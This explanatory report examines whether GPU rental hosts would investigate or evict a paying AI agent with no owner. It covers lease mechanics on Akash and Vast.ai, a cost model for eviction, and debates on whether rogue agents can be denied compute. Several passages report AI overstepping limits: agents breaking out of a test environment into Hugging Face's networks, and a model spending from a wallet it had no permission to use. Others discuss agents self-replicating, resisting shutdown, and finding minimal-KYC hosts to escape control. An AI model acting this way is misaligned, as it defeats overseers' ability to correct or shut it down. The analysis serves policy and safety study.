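# Whether paid GPU hosts have any incentive to investigate or evict a profitable AI tenant

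## How a GPU lease works, and who the tenant in question is

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips on which most artificial intelligence (AI) models run. Their owners can rent them out by the hour or by the second, and online marketplaces match them with customers. The host is the person or company that rents the machine out, and the tenant is whoever pays for it, which may be an AI system. Some marketplaces take payment in cryptocurrency tokens. A tenant there needs little more than a funded wallet, and the host usually never learns who the tenant is.

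Developers have recently begun giving wallets to AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out its own steps. Some researchers expect agents will soon earn money, rent the machines they run on and continue operating with no person responsible for them. A host would earn as much from such a tenant as from any other. Whether the host has any reason to investigate or evict it depends first on how a lease works and what a host can see.

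### One lease from start to finish

Akash Network is a marketplace that records its orders, bids and leases on a public blockchain. The tenant posts an order listing the processors, memory and storage it needs, and sometimes a particular GPU model. Each host's software checks whether the host can fill the order and, if so, submits a bid. According to *Providers & Leases*, Akash Network's guide for tenants, most bids arrive within 30 to 120 seconds. The tenant accepts one, and the blockchain confirms the lease about six seconds later. The tenant sends its manifest only after that confirmation. The manifest is a file that lists the programs to run, their settings, the network ports they need and any credentials for fetching private software. It goes directly to the host and never appears on the blockchain, so the host commits its hardware before it can learn what will run there.

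The tenant deposits money in escrow in advance, and the escrow pays the host over time. The host quotes a price per block, the batch of transactions that the blockchain adds roughly every six seconds. In Akash Network's worked example, a bid of 10,000 units a block comes to 6 ACT (the marketplace's compute credit) an hour, or $4,320 over thirty days at about a dollar per ACT. The example illustrates the arithmetic and is not a guide to market prices. While the deposit lasts, the host runs almost no risk of an unpaid bill. The host also locks up some AKT, the network's own token, for as long as a bid or lease is open.

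Either side can permanently close a lease, although a host may have agreed beforehand to a notice period, which Akash calls a reclamation window. If the escrow runs out, the containers (the isolated packages in which the tenant's programs run) also stop, and the tenant has to start over with a new deployment. The tenant doesn't have to give a name at any step.

On Vast.ai, unlike Akash, a company acts as an intermediary between hosts and renters. Hosts list machines at a price and for a maximum period, and a renter accepts an offer as it stands. A container then starts on the host's machine, and the renter is charged by the second, plus a storage fee for as long as the container exists. A renter who pays the fixed on-demand rate keeps the machine until the agreed period ends. A renter who chooses the cheaper interruptible rate bids for the machine, and the work pauses when somebody bids more,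 so losing a machine for commercial reasons is an ordinary part of the product for some renters. The company matters for anonymity because it could try to find out who is renting, whereas an Akash host has a wallet address and a manifest to go on.

### Who the hosts are, and how little they decide

Hosts on Vast.ai range from individuals with one gaming PC to data centres of the highest reliability grade. Between them are small data centres with a few racks and resellers, who rent capacity from a larger facility and let it out at a margin. A data centre may employ someone whose job includes reading abuse complaints, but a hobbyist almost certainly does not. A reseller depends on the larger facility, which can cut it off. Akash Network instead sorts hosts by track record. Its established hosts have run for at least six months with uptime above 99%, while hosts less than a month old charge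 lower prices to attract tenants.

Hosts of all sizes leave most decisions to software. On Akash, the bidding program compares an order with spare capacity and quotes a price, with no need for a person to read the order. On Vast.ai, the renter picks the offer, so the host doesn't choose individual renters. Ordinarily, nobody on the host's side has looked at the lease. Tenants do most of the vetting. Akash Network's guide for tenants, as one would expect, advises them to check a host's uptime, its reputation in the community's chat channels and its time in operation. Akash also lets tenants restrict an order to hosts that have passed an audit.

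### What makes an agent self-sovereign

The most exact account of the tenant in question comes from four researchers in Singapore and Berkeley. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define such an agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. Their definition has four parts:

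- Operational independence: the system carries out tasks without a person overseeing it in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money, compute credit or paid services to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other infrastructure, which makes it hard for any one party to shut down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

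The economic core is a break-even condition. Over some period, say a week, expected revenue has to cover running costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

R is the agent's revenue. The costs are, in order, inference (running the model to produce output), outside tools and services, server rental, transaction fees, and waste from failed or repeated attempts. The host collects the server rental. If the agent runs its own model on the rented GPU, most of the inference cost goes to the host too.

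Qu and colleagues cite two figures that allow a rough estimate of the margin. One developer reported that his agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and the model maker MiniMax reports running costs of about a dollar an hour under certain configurations. Over a 168-hour week, an agent with that income and that model would have about $32 left for everything else. This estimate is only suggestive, because both figures are self-reported and they come from different systems. At $6 an hour, the price in the Akash example, the GPU alone would cost about $1,000 a week.

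The paper then sets out four levels of independence, each with its own weak point.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the process or revokes the credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds funds, buys its own services and breaks even | A host or account provider shuts down the instance, whatever the agent's balance |
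| 3. Replication-persistent | Starts copies of itself on new machines and hands over keys and memory | Takedowns that outpace new copies |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revises its own strategies, tools and code, and tests the changes | No single party, on the paper's account |

A host's decision matters most at Level 2, where closing one lease can end the agent no matter how much money it has. From Level 3 upwards, closing a lease removes only one of the agent's copies.

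A self-sovereign agent can still have an owner. Qu and colleagues sketch arrangements in which copies of an agent share a wallet with their developer, or pay the developer part of their surplus as a kind of tax. They expect these arrangements to appear early because developers profit from them. Such an agent runs itself, but the person collecting the money could in principle answer for it. An agent can also lose its owner by accident. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, describe owners who die, lose the keys, or belong to an online collective that drifts apart. Nothing on the blockchain marks the change, and the host keeps receiving the same payments from the same address.

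### The case to test

The tenant in question is an AI agent with no owner. It pays on time, stays within the resources it rented, breaks no rule that the host can see and draws no complaints. This report focuses on this harder case because an agent that fell behind on payment or attacked other people's networks would give the host the same reasons to act as a human tenant would.

A suspicious host would have to establish that the tenant is an AI, that nobody is responsible for it, and that it is dangerous. Evidence for any one of these is weak evidence for the others.

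Finding an AI model on the machine does not show that the tenant is an AI. People rent GPUs to run models, so a container with a language model inside is ordinary. The host would need to know whether the model is also the customer, but a cryptographic key signs for a lease in the same way whether a person or a program controls it. Having a wallet does not prove that an agent is independent either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey edited by two members of the academic Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, lists that inference among the field's misconceptions, since whoever administers an agent's servers can still switch them off.

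It is harder to establish that nobody answers for the tenant, because a person who values privacy and an agent with no person behind it both appear as an address. The host may also be unable to look inside the tenant's environment. Hu and Fangting describe agents that run in trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that hide their contents from outsiders. An agent there can generate keys that nobody else can extract, including the person who deployed it.

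An AI agent without an owner is not necessarily dangerous. The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional distinguishes "rogue" from "self-sovereign" agents, and its author expects some agents without owners to do lawful, useful work and others to turn to crime because it can pay well. Agents run by people already cause harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes instructions, captured by the security firm Symantec, for an agent that could take up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval. The agent has human operators and uses other people's AI models without paying, which Symantec's researchers note leaves the victim with the bill. Someone whose hardware it used would also have a cost and a grievance, while the orderly tenant gives its host neither.

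### How far such agents exist in late 2026

By late October 2026 there was no confirmed case of an ownerless agent paying for its own hosting. This is weaker evidence of their absence than it sounds, because a well-behaved one would look to its host like any other customer. In April, Qu and colleagues also acknowledged the "current absence" of fully self-sovereign agents, which they blamed on the economics. They cited the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on freelance projects in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of jobs from start to finish. Models have improved a good deal since, so that number should not carry much weight now.

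Getting software to rent its own servers looks close to a solved problem. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built a fleet of file-sharing servers that follow fixed rules and use no language model. Every twelve hours each server checks its finances. If it has less than thirty days of rent in hand, it buys more, which makes it a very reliable payer for the host. If it has plenty, it rents another server, installs a copy of itself there and passes on 40% of its remaining bitcoin. If it has less than two days left, it sends its money to the richest server in the fleet and lets the lease lapse.

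Researchers tested the real code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and of SporeStack, a marketplace that sells servers for bitcoin. Given €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and died out on day 153. A second run kept roughly 40 to 80 servers running for most of 510 days, but only on simulated income that the researchers set at ten times the rent, partly to make up for payments that their test network dropped. They say that income is well above what file-sharing would realistically earn. A person still starts the first server, and every server fetches new code from one repository each minute, so whoever controls the repository controls the fleet.

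The developer Sigil Wen made a bolder claim, announcing that he had created the first AI to fund its own existence, improve itself and replicate without human intervention. According to the crypto outlet Bankless, Wen's project Conway includes Automaton, an open-source agent template that monitors its wallet and stops when the balance reaches zero, and Conway Cloud, which sells servers and model use for stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency) with no account or identity check. Bankless adds that nobody has yet verified whether the service delivers at any meaningful scale. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reported an objection from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, that such agents have little sovereignty because the models behind them belong to centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company can cut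 off an agent that calls its model over the internet. Such an agent can also run on a cheap ordinary server, so the agents that need a GPU are those that run their own models.

AI agents have had less success earning money than buying things. In *OpenLife* (2026), researchers ran language-model agents for months. One agent collected its essays into a short book, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. That was the first money any of the agents had earned outside tasks the researchers set, and it would rent a GPU for five hours at a dollar an hour.

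Spore.fun, launched in 2024, comes nearer to break-even. Its agents hold wallets, breed successors and issue their own crypto tokens to pay for their upkeep. Some lines have died out under market pressure. Hu and Fangting nonetheless treat it as a model for the stage at which a human still holds the owner's keys and takes the surplus. Qu and colleagues count it and the chatbot Truth Terminal as partial cases. They regard most such systems as fragile because they depend on a single source of income, usually selling novelty tokens.

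Agents have also acted outside their owners' control without becoming tenants anywhere. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test environment and into the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their weights, the numbers that make up a model, stayed on OpenAI's machines. As Hyperdimensional notes, the agents did not copy themselves out or try to obtain replacement computing power, and OpenAI could have shut them down. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a smaller episode from June. An OpenAI research model, asked to update a crypto trading app, failed to get free test tokens and spent tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens were nearly worthless and paid for a software test, so the episode shows only that a model found funds nobody had given it.

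Someone may eventually release ownerless agents. Hyperdimensional reports that its author has met people, some of them well resourced, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents as performance art or because they believe software cannot be unsafe. This account is second-hand and names no one. Releasing such agents on a token-paid marketplace would require a model that anyone can download, a funded wallet and a host whose software accepts the order.

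## Four views on what hosts will do

Writers on ownerless agents disagree about what happens once a host's software has accepted one. Some expect the host to keep any customer that pays. Others expect governments or other businesses to force it to act, or expect hosts to turn away tenants that would embarrass them. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, is more concerned with whether anyone should shut out an agent that obeys the law. Most of these writers were discussing rogue AI in general and mention hosts only in passing, so the implications of each view for one host with one paying tenant have to be inferred.

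### Income decides, so the agent stays

A business usually wants to know a customer's name in case it has to chase a debt, but on Akash the escrow removes that need. A tenant that nobody could take to court is therefore no worse a credit risk than a registered company. A host that cares only about income has no reason to ask who the tenant is, let alone evict it.

Haseeb Qureshi, a crypto venture investor, makes a matching argument from the agent's side in Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026), a podcast interview whose title misspells his name. He describes legal contracts as unpredictable, since the parties may not know which state's courts will hear a dispute, whether a judge will strike out a clause, or who will sit on the jury. A smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out an agreement automatically, does what its code specifies, and an AI agent can check that code step by step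 before agreeing to it. Qureshi concludes that crypto suits AI agents better than it suits people. He mostly has in mind agents that act for a human owner, but the reasoning applies equally well to an agent that acts for nobody. Such an agent would not need a lawyer, a bank or a court to enter a lease with automatic payment from escrow.

Qureshi also expects crime. "You cannot enforce the law against an AI agent," he told Bankless, because no state can put one in jail, so he thinks agents have an advantage over people in scams and hacking. Ball expects something similar because he thinks agents will compete for online gig work until it pays them only enough to survive, leaving crime as one of the better-paid alternatives. If they are right, some ownerless agents will have plenty of money for rent. The host would see only punctual payments, because the crimes would happen on other people's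 computers.

This argument overlooks the host. A state cannot jail an agent, but it can fine or jail the owner of the machine the agent runs on. If Qureshi is right, the host could even be at greater risk, because prosecutors with nobody else to punish might pursue whoever took the agent's money.

The income may also be less unusual than it looks. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2024) warns that AI safety researchers are neglecting agents that can copy themselves and adapt without human help. He applies the break-even test to a GPU that costs a dollar an hour. An agent that steadily earns more than that can pay for copies of itself, so the number of agents could grow exponentially until something limits it.

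A commenter under the post replied that ordinary companies would be the first to run profitable agents, ones that a human manager could still switch off. These companies would keep renting GPUs as long as their agents earned more than they cost. Competition would push down the price of AI services, or push up the price of computing, until agents earned only what they cost to run. An ownerless agent would then pay the same rent as any other customer, and with that much demand for GPUs, the host could replace it quickly. The host has a much stronger reason to keep the agent when demand is weak and an empty machine might stay empty.

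### Outside pressure decides

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, wrote a long reply to Segerie's post arguing that the threat was overrated. He thought agents living on their own would be stuck at the edges of society, always fending off people trying to find them and shut them down. If they grew large enough to spend serious money, they would also have to fool the police. In his comments, collected in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, he considered it hard to stop agents earning money through crime, but wrote that "the 'paying for compute' part is relatively easy to stop", meaning their purchase of processing power from hosts.

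His reason is that such agents become easier to notice as they do more work. A group of them spending millions of dollars on compute would amount to a large criminal organisation, which the authorities have many ways to detect. Ngo doesn't spell it out, but the hardware can also be physically located. Even if a wallet is anonymous, a GPU's owner needs electricity and an internet connection from companies that know which building it is in.

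Hjalmar Wijk disagreed. He is a researcher at METR and, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, later co-led its study of what new models could get away with inside the companies that build them. He said many places rent out GPUs with "extremely minimal KYC" ("know your customer" checks on a client's identity). Even if the United States and its allies began confiscating or buying up gaming GPUs, he argued, agents could still get hardware as long as some other countries had looser rules, perhaps to attract AI talent. He also expected much of the world to have colocation operators who "don't ask too many questions".

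Wijk's remark is about colocation operators, which rent out space, power and a network connection for machines that the customer supplies, rather than about GPU hosts. The incentive is much the same, though, because both earn money from customers they might have to turn away if they asked questions and learned the answers.

Wijk and Ngo disagreed less than their opening positions suggest. Wijk agreed that limiting the scale of rogue AI operations "is certainly possible". He thought the world could keep them out of most of the GPU supply, and that their position would worsen as manufacturers and governments took more care over newer chips. He said he was not claiming that they could get 5% of all GPUs or take over, only that AI agents at roughly human level would be difficult to shut down *completely*, even if the world made a concerted effort. Ngo mostly argued that agents confined to the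 margins would not matter much. Both can be right if most hosts comply with pressure and a few do not. The agents would then end up with those few, which would gain the customers that more cautious hosts turned away.

Ryan Greenblatt leaned towards Wijk on the practical question. "It doesn't seem that easy to lock down legitimate compute to me," he wrote. Ngo had argued that a world able to pause AI development could easily throttle these agents too. Greenblatt thought this was perhaps 60% likely, which was too uncertain to be comforting.

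Segerie's own objection applies more directly to the orderly tenant. He doubted that people would try to react at all. He thought they would respond to something openly menacing, but might not respond to other self-sustaining agents. He also doubted that identity checks by hosting companies would solve the whole problem, and he pointed out that rules against harmful agents would burden useful AI projects too. Another commenter asked Ngo why he expected a constant hunt, and put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at about 60%. This commenter did not think the arguments could support much more than 70%.

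These percentages are personal guesses from 2024, and none of them is about hosts. The exchange is more useful for the mechanism it describes, in which detection improves as spending grows. At the Akash example's price of $4,320 for a thirty-day lease, an agent or group of agents spending a million dollars a month would hold about 230 leases. The total might interest the police, but a host with one of the leases would see an ordinary customer. Those who can look across many leases, such as investigators or a marketplace company, are better placed to notice. Akash's leases are on a public blockchain, so in principle anyone could add up what one wallet spends on them. The host would have no reason to act until somebody told it the total.

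No one has yet tested Ngo's claim in practice either. Segerie thought that regulating openly available AI models would first take a "big warning shot", and some readers may think this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The episode shows how a company treats its own runaway software, but not how an independent host would act if it stood to lose rent, because OpenAI both developed and hosted the agents.

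### Hosts' own standards decide

A host might also evict a tenant to avoid being associated with it. In *Provider Content Moderation*, a proposal to the Akash community, Anil Murty (2024) writes that "Providers need to protect themselves and their company/ brand from being tarnished". (Akash calls its hosts providers.) He proposes a shared list of applications known to be offensive, sorted by region, which each host could edit to suit its own policies. The host's software would check programs against the list and keep unwanted ones off the machine. The proposal was still a draft when Murty last updated it in July 2025.

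The strongest version of this view is that hosts would act on their own, without a new law or an outside investigator. A data centre that sells to businesses has a reputation to protect, and it would give up some income to avoid the headline "company houses runaway AI". Many companies turn down lawful customers for similar reasons. A host might also believe that it is wrong to run software nobody is accountable for, and accept the lost income.

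Brand protection is a limited safeguard. A host's reputation can suffer only if somebody finds out about the tenant, and an orderly tenant draws no attention. A hobbyist with one gaming PC has hardly any brand to protect. A list of offensive applications would not help either, because an ownerless agent may run the same language model as an ordinary customer. A host guided by publicity might even evict a harmless agent that journalists had written about and keep a dangerous one that nobody had noticed.

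Standards can also discourage a host from interfering with its tenants. Chainscore Labs, a blockchain consultancy, argues strongly for neutral hosting. It says Amazon's and Google's clouds are single points of failure and control, which makes it possible to censor AI projects and overcharge them. It argues that "Permissionless compute is the antidote", meaning computing that anyone can rent without approval, on networks such as Akash.

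The reasoning behind this is respectable, even though the firm has a commercial interest in it. A host that can evict an AI agent because people dislike it can evict a dissident or an unpopular research group on the same grounds. Hosts will also make mistakes, because a wallet address and a container reveal little about a tenant. An inspection meant for someone else would harm a tenant who has good reasons for needing privacy. A host that takes neutrality seriously refuses to investigate because that is part of the service it sells, not because the agent pays its rent on time.

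Chainscore Labs cites more than 500,000 leases on Akash as evidence of demand. The leases show that people want GPUs from the network, but not how many came for neutrality and how many for a low price. Customers who came for the price might not mind a host that asked questions.

Murty's proposal is fairly easy to reconcile with the neutral position, because his tools would leave the choice with each host and the network would still have no central censor. For the same reason, the tools could not keep an ownerless agent off the network. An agent that one host turned away could place a new order, and another host's software would bid on it.

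### A lawful agent should keep its access

In September 2026, Ball wrote that he expects lawmakers to want a ban on self-sovereign agents and thinks a ban would mostly be a mistake. Some of these agents may do useful work. If the law shuts all of them out of legitimate business, those that would have worked lawfully can support themselves only through crime. He compares this with the War on Drugs, in which prohibition made many of the harms of the drug trade worse.

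He wants every agent to carry a lasting identifier, much as an American keeps one Social Security number for life. The identifier would link an agent to the person it acts for or show that it has no owner. Agents that committed crimes would lose their assets and their access to the legitimate economy, while lawful agents could keep trading.

For a host, this means that lacking an owner is not sufficient grounds for evicting a tenant. The host may still have reason to ask who is renting, because Ball treats anonymity as a separate issue. He defends anonymous speech, including anonymous social media accounts, but objects to some anonymous purchases. "It should probably not be possible to have an anonymous Amazon Web Services account" with large-scale computing behind it, he writes, and he would apply the same rule to orders for synthetic DNA. The tenant in question is both ownerless and anonymous.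 Ball would let it stay despite its having no owner, but he would object to its anonymity if the machine were powerful enough.

Ball gives no figure for "large-scale". A single gaming PC presumably falls below any sensible threshold and a data centre's racks may well exceed it, but many marketplace leases fall somewhere in between. Hosts also have no list to consult. Ball says nobody is close to building the identity system he describes, so even a host that fully agreed with him would have to decide without it.

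The drug comparison doesn't give enough support to Ball's claim that a ban leads to crime. A drug user still wants the drug after the dealer disappears, but an agent with no machine to run on does nothing. Ball calls the cost of computing the one intrinsic limit on how far agents can multiply. If so, refusing them compute ought to work better than most prohibitions. A ban would drive agents into crime only if some hosts kept accepting them, or if the agents could steal the compute they could not rent. Ball does expect this. He considers the arrival of self-sovereign agents inevitable, and he thinks groups of them could spread over dozens of cloud companies and become very hard to dismantle. His case against a ban therefore depends on Wijk being right that outside pressure will always miss someone.

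An eviction also restricts an agent much less than a ban. An agent that loses one lease can look for another, and it loses access to lawful work only if most hosts make the same choice. A host can therefore end one lease without causing the harm Ball fears. But a large marketplace that evicted every ownerless agent as a rule would come close to privately imposing the ban he opposes.

Segerie's more basic objection is that good behaviour today may not last. Agents that survive will tend to be those that are good at surviving, so the population would drift towards self-preservation whatever its members were like at the start. He mentions a simulation of evolution in which creatures played dead to avoid elimination, and he suggests that AI agents might learn something similar. For agents that can adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown, he put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of human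 control at 60%. On this reasoning, an orderly tenant is a problem because its good behaviour gives nobody a reason to stop it while stopping it is still easy.

Ngo called the argument from natural selection fairly weak. Segerie conceded that evolution is slow compared with deliberate design, but he expected developers of openly available AI to design better agents because such agents would make money. The two disagree about how quickly agents change and who changes them, which a host can't settle by inspecting one container. Someone persuaded by Segerie would still want the agent evicted, while Ball would wait until it did something wrong.

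### Where the disagreement is about values

More facts would settle some of this disagreement. Ngo and Wijk want the same outcome but differ over how many agents would get around the controls. If governments pressured hosts and most agents lost their machines, both Ngo and Wijk would learn something from how many agents were left.

Ball and Chainscore Labs would both let a lawful agent with no owner stay on its host, but for nearly opposite reasons. Chainscore Labs holds that nobody should be in a position to question a tenant, while Ball thinks somebody should first have checked the tenant and found nothing wrong. They would disagree about a tenant that refuses to identify itself. Facts would not settle that disagreement, because it is a choice between the privacy of people who rent computing power and the ability to trace harm back to its source.

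Ball and Segerie disagree about who carries the burden of proof. Ball accepts some risk from agents that have done nothing wrong, partly because he thinks they are coming anyway and partly because they may do useful work. Segerie considers survival without human control dangerous in itself and wants an international treaty to stop such agents from spreading. Two people who agreed on every probability in the exchange could still disagree on this, because it depends on how much useful work would justify a small chance of irreversible harm.

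Qureshi predicts that income will decide what hosts do, but does not defend them morally. Evidence that hosts keep profitable agents would support the prediction without showing that they are right to keep them. People can easily mistake such evidence for a moral defence, especially if they own GPUs.

### Four questions of fact

Four factual disputes remain, and evidence from ordinary hosting can at least narrow them:

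- **Is this tenant worth more to the host than the next one?** If another customer would take the machine within hours at the same price, the income argument loses most of its force and a mild worry could be enough to tip the decision. If the machine would stand idle, a host that acts on its doubts pays for them.
- **Do marketplace rules make a host pay for evicting?** Lost deposits, lower ratings or an agreed notice period could deter even a host that wants the agent gone. Rules that let hosts leave freely would put the choice back with their owners and their standards.
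- **Does the law reach a host that does not know what its tenant is?** Ngo's pressure has to come from somewhere, and legal liability is an obvious source. But if the law acts only on what a host knows, looking into a tenant may create a risk that the host did not have before.
- **Do operators give up income when somebody warns or asks them?** The expectation that outside pressure decides assumes that most of them do. Wijk's reply needs only a minority who do not, and a host that ignores a warning about a human criminal is unlikely to evict an AI agent that has harmed nobody.

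## What it costs a host to evict a paying tenant

A host that evicts a tenant loses the rent but can lease the machine to somebody else, so the eviction costs it the difference between what this tenant would have paid and what the next one pays. Eight H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, bring their host roughly $13,000 a month, but evicting the tenant may cost less than $100 if another customer is waiting.

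### The host's calculation

An eviction can cost a host money in three ways:

- **Idle hours.** The machine earns nothing during the refill time, the hours it stands empty between tenants. Each of those hours costs the host its margin, meaning the rent it would have received minus the running costs it saves.
- **A lower price.** If the next tenant pays less, the host loses the difference for as long as the old tenant would have stayed.
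- **Lost bookings.** Closing leases early may lower the host's rating on the marketplace and drive away later customers.

On the other side is the loss the host can expect if it keeps the tenant, which is the chance that the tenant is harmful multiplied by what the harm would cost the host. Eviction pays when

$$mT + d(L - T) + B < qH$$

m is the hourly margin, T the refill time, d the hourly price difference, L the number of hours the tenant would have stayed, and B the value of lost bookings. On the right side, q is the chance of harm and H its cost to the host. If the tenant would have left before the machine found a new customer, only L idle hours count and the price difference term is zero.

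H covers only the host's own losses, such as a closed account, a lost internet connection or legal fees. If an agent stole a million dollars from strangers and nobody traced the theft to the machine, H would be zero.

The next tenant will also be a stranger and might also be harmful, so q should be the extra chance of harm from the current tenant compared with an ordinary replacement. An orderly tenant gives the host no evidence that it is worse than a replacement, so q is about zero. Any cost of eviction, even a dollar, is then enough reason for a host that cares only about money to keep the tenant.

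The margin also differs from accounting profit, because loan payments and depreciation continue whether or not the machine is rented. An empty machine saves the host little beyond electricity. A reseller that pays a data centre $15 an hour for a server and rents it out for $18 makes a $3 profit, but it loses the full $18 for each idle hour because it still owes the $15.

### Estimating the refill time

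Marketplaces tend to publish occupancy, the share of time that machines have tenants, and a refill time can be worked out from it. If tenants occupy a machine for a share u of the time and the average lease lasts A hours, the average gap between leases is

$$G = A \times \frac{1-u}{u}$$

Vast.ai's own earnings guide, *How Much Money Can You Earn Renting Out Your GPU on Vast.ai?* (Team Vast, 2026), assumes 80% occupancy in its example of a hobbyist's machine. Akash Network reports a steady 60% for its GPUs in 2025. If leases last a day on average, the average gap between them is 6 hours at 80% occupancy and 16 hours at 60%. If they last a week, the gap is 42 hours at 80% and 112 hours, or nearly five days, at 60%.

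Neither occupancy figure is independent. Vast.ai wants to recruit hosts, and Akash's average mixes popular chips with ones that few people want. A funding proposal to the Akash community, which Polkachu reproduces, describes H100s, H200s and A100s as the network's most used resources, so those chips probably find new tenants faster than average. But the proposal asks for money to keep them on the network, so it may overstate demand.

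### A hobbyist and a small data centre

Hobbyists can rent out a single gaming card through several services. The Utah company Salad lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*, which adds that the profitability of newer rivals is unproven. Akash opened a trial programme called Homenode to owners of consumer GPUs in early 2026 (Javed, 2026, *Akash Network*).

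Suppose the hobbyist owns one RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card from 2022. On 14 November 2026, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* listed typical Vast.ai rates of $0.196 an hour for the older RTX 3090 and $0.669 for the newer RTX 5090. On 3 December, another tracker, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index*, listed machines with several RTX 4090s at about $0.46 an hour per card, but those cards have 48 GB of memory, twice the usual amount. Renters on Vast.ai pay about 25% more than hosts receive, so one such card earns its owner about $0.37 an hour. An ordinary 4090 probably earns less, perhaps about $0.30 an hour.

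The hobbyist's PC might draw half a kilowatt more under load than when idle. At an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, evicting the tenant saves 10 cents an hour in electricity, so the owner loses a margin of 20 cents an hour. If the owner wanted the PC back for an evening of gaming anyway, eviction costs nothing.

Prices for the data centre's eight H100s are easier to find. overfeed.news gives a typical Vast.ai rate of $2.84 an hour for the server version of the chip. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide on Akash's website last updated in November, advertises the chip on Akash for $2.73. Both are close to the $2.74 that an index of completed rentals showed on 16 October (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). After Vast.ai's markup, the host would receive about $2.25 an hour per chip, or $18 for all eight. If the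 server and its cooling draw 10 kilowatts more under load, at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the margin is $16.50 an hour.

The table applies both margins to three refill times, assuming that the next tenant pays the same price and the host's rating doesn't suffer. The cost of harm is a guess. For the hobbyist, $1,000 covers a lost account and some trouble with an internet provider. For the data centre, $20,000 would cover about a month offline and $8,000 in legal fees.

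| | Hobbyist, one RTX 4090 | Data centre, eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly margin | $0.20 | $16.50 |
| Cost of a 6-hour refill | $1.20 | $99 |
| Cost of a 5-day refill | $24 | $1,980 |
| Cost of a 20-day refill | $96 | $7,920 |
| Assumed cost to the host of a harmful tenant | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Extra chance of harm that justifies eviction, 6-hour refill | 0.12% | 0.5% |
| The same, 5-day refill | 2.4% | 10% |
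| The same, 20-day refill | 9.6% | 40% |

If another customer is waiting, a 1-in-200 chance that the tenant will harm the data centre is enough reason to evict. If the server would stand empty for 20 days, the data centre should keep the tenant even when the chance of harm is almost one in two. The hobbyist's losses are small in every row, so a hobbyist who felt uneasy might accept them without doing any calculation.

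The cost of an eviction depends much more on the refill time than on the rent. If each H100 earned the host only $2 an hour and the server cost $2 an hour to run, the margin would be $14 an hour. A 6-hour refill would then cost $84 and a 20-day refill 80 times as much, $6,720. Both figures are about 15% lower than in the table.

Hosts can also reduce the loss from a long gap by renting to interruptible customers, who accept that a higher bidder may displace them. On Vast.ai, these customers pay 50–80% less than the on-demand rate, so filling a 20-day gap with them would cut the data centre's loss from $7,920 to between $4,320 and $6,912. Cutting the price by 10% would cost a host $1,296 over a thirty-day lease, which is worthwhile if it brings in a customer more than about 80 hours sooner.

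### Shortage and glut

A GPU shortage makes eviction cheap because the host can quickly rent the machine to someone else. In early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU, and customers who had machines would not give them up. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

A price rise that steep can make eviction profitable. If a tenant had rented eight H100s for a year at the October price, a new customer in March would have paid $5.20 an hour more for the same server, or over $26,000 more across the remaining seven months. The host would have had a reason to evict the tenant even if it was certain the tenant was harmless, and only its contract or the marketplace's penalties would have deterred it.

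In a glut, an evicted tenant's server can sit empty until the lease would have ended. If the host already has an empty server, the next customer would have taken that one anyway, so freeing another gains the host nothing. Until its spare machines fill up, the host loses the whole margin on the evicted tenant, or about $35,600 with ninety days left on eight H100s. That loss is close to the entire remaining rent, whereas in a shortage it would be much smaller.

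In late 2026, GPU rents were rising in some markets and falling in others. In India, customers renewing one-year H100 contracts faced price increases of 50–70%, and some were signing for at least three years to protect themselves, an executive at the cloud provider Neysa told Mint (*Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*). Elsewhere in Asia, data centres that had relied on Chinese customers were trying to sell spare capacity to American ones after Washington tightened its export rules. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the hourly price of Nvidia's newer B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though it was still above the $4.55 of a year earlier. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis note that SpaceX had cut some rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by as much as 35%.

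A host probably waits longer to find a new tenant for a gaming card than for an H100. In mid-November, overfeed.news counted 39 offers of the RTX 5090 on Vast.ai and four of the server version of the H100. Offer counts are a rough guide, since a chip can be scarce on one marketplace because its owners offer it elsewhere.

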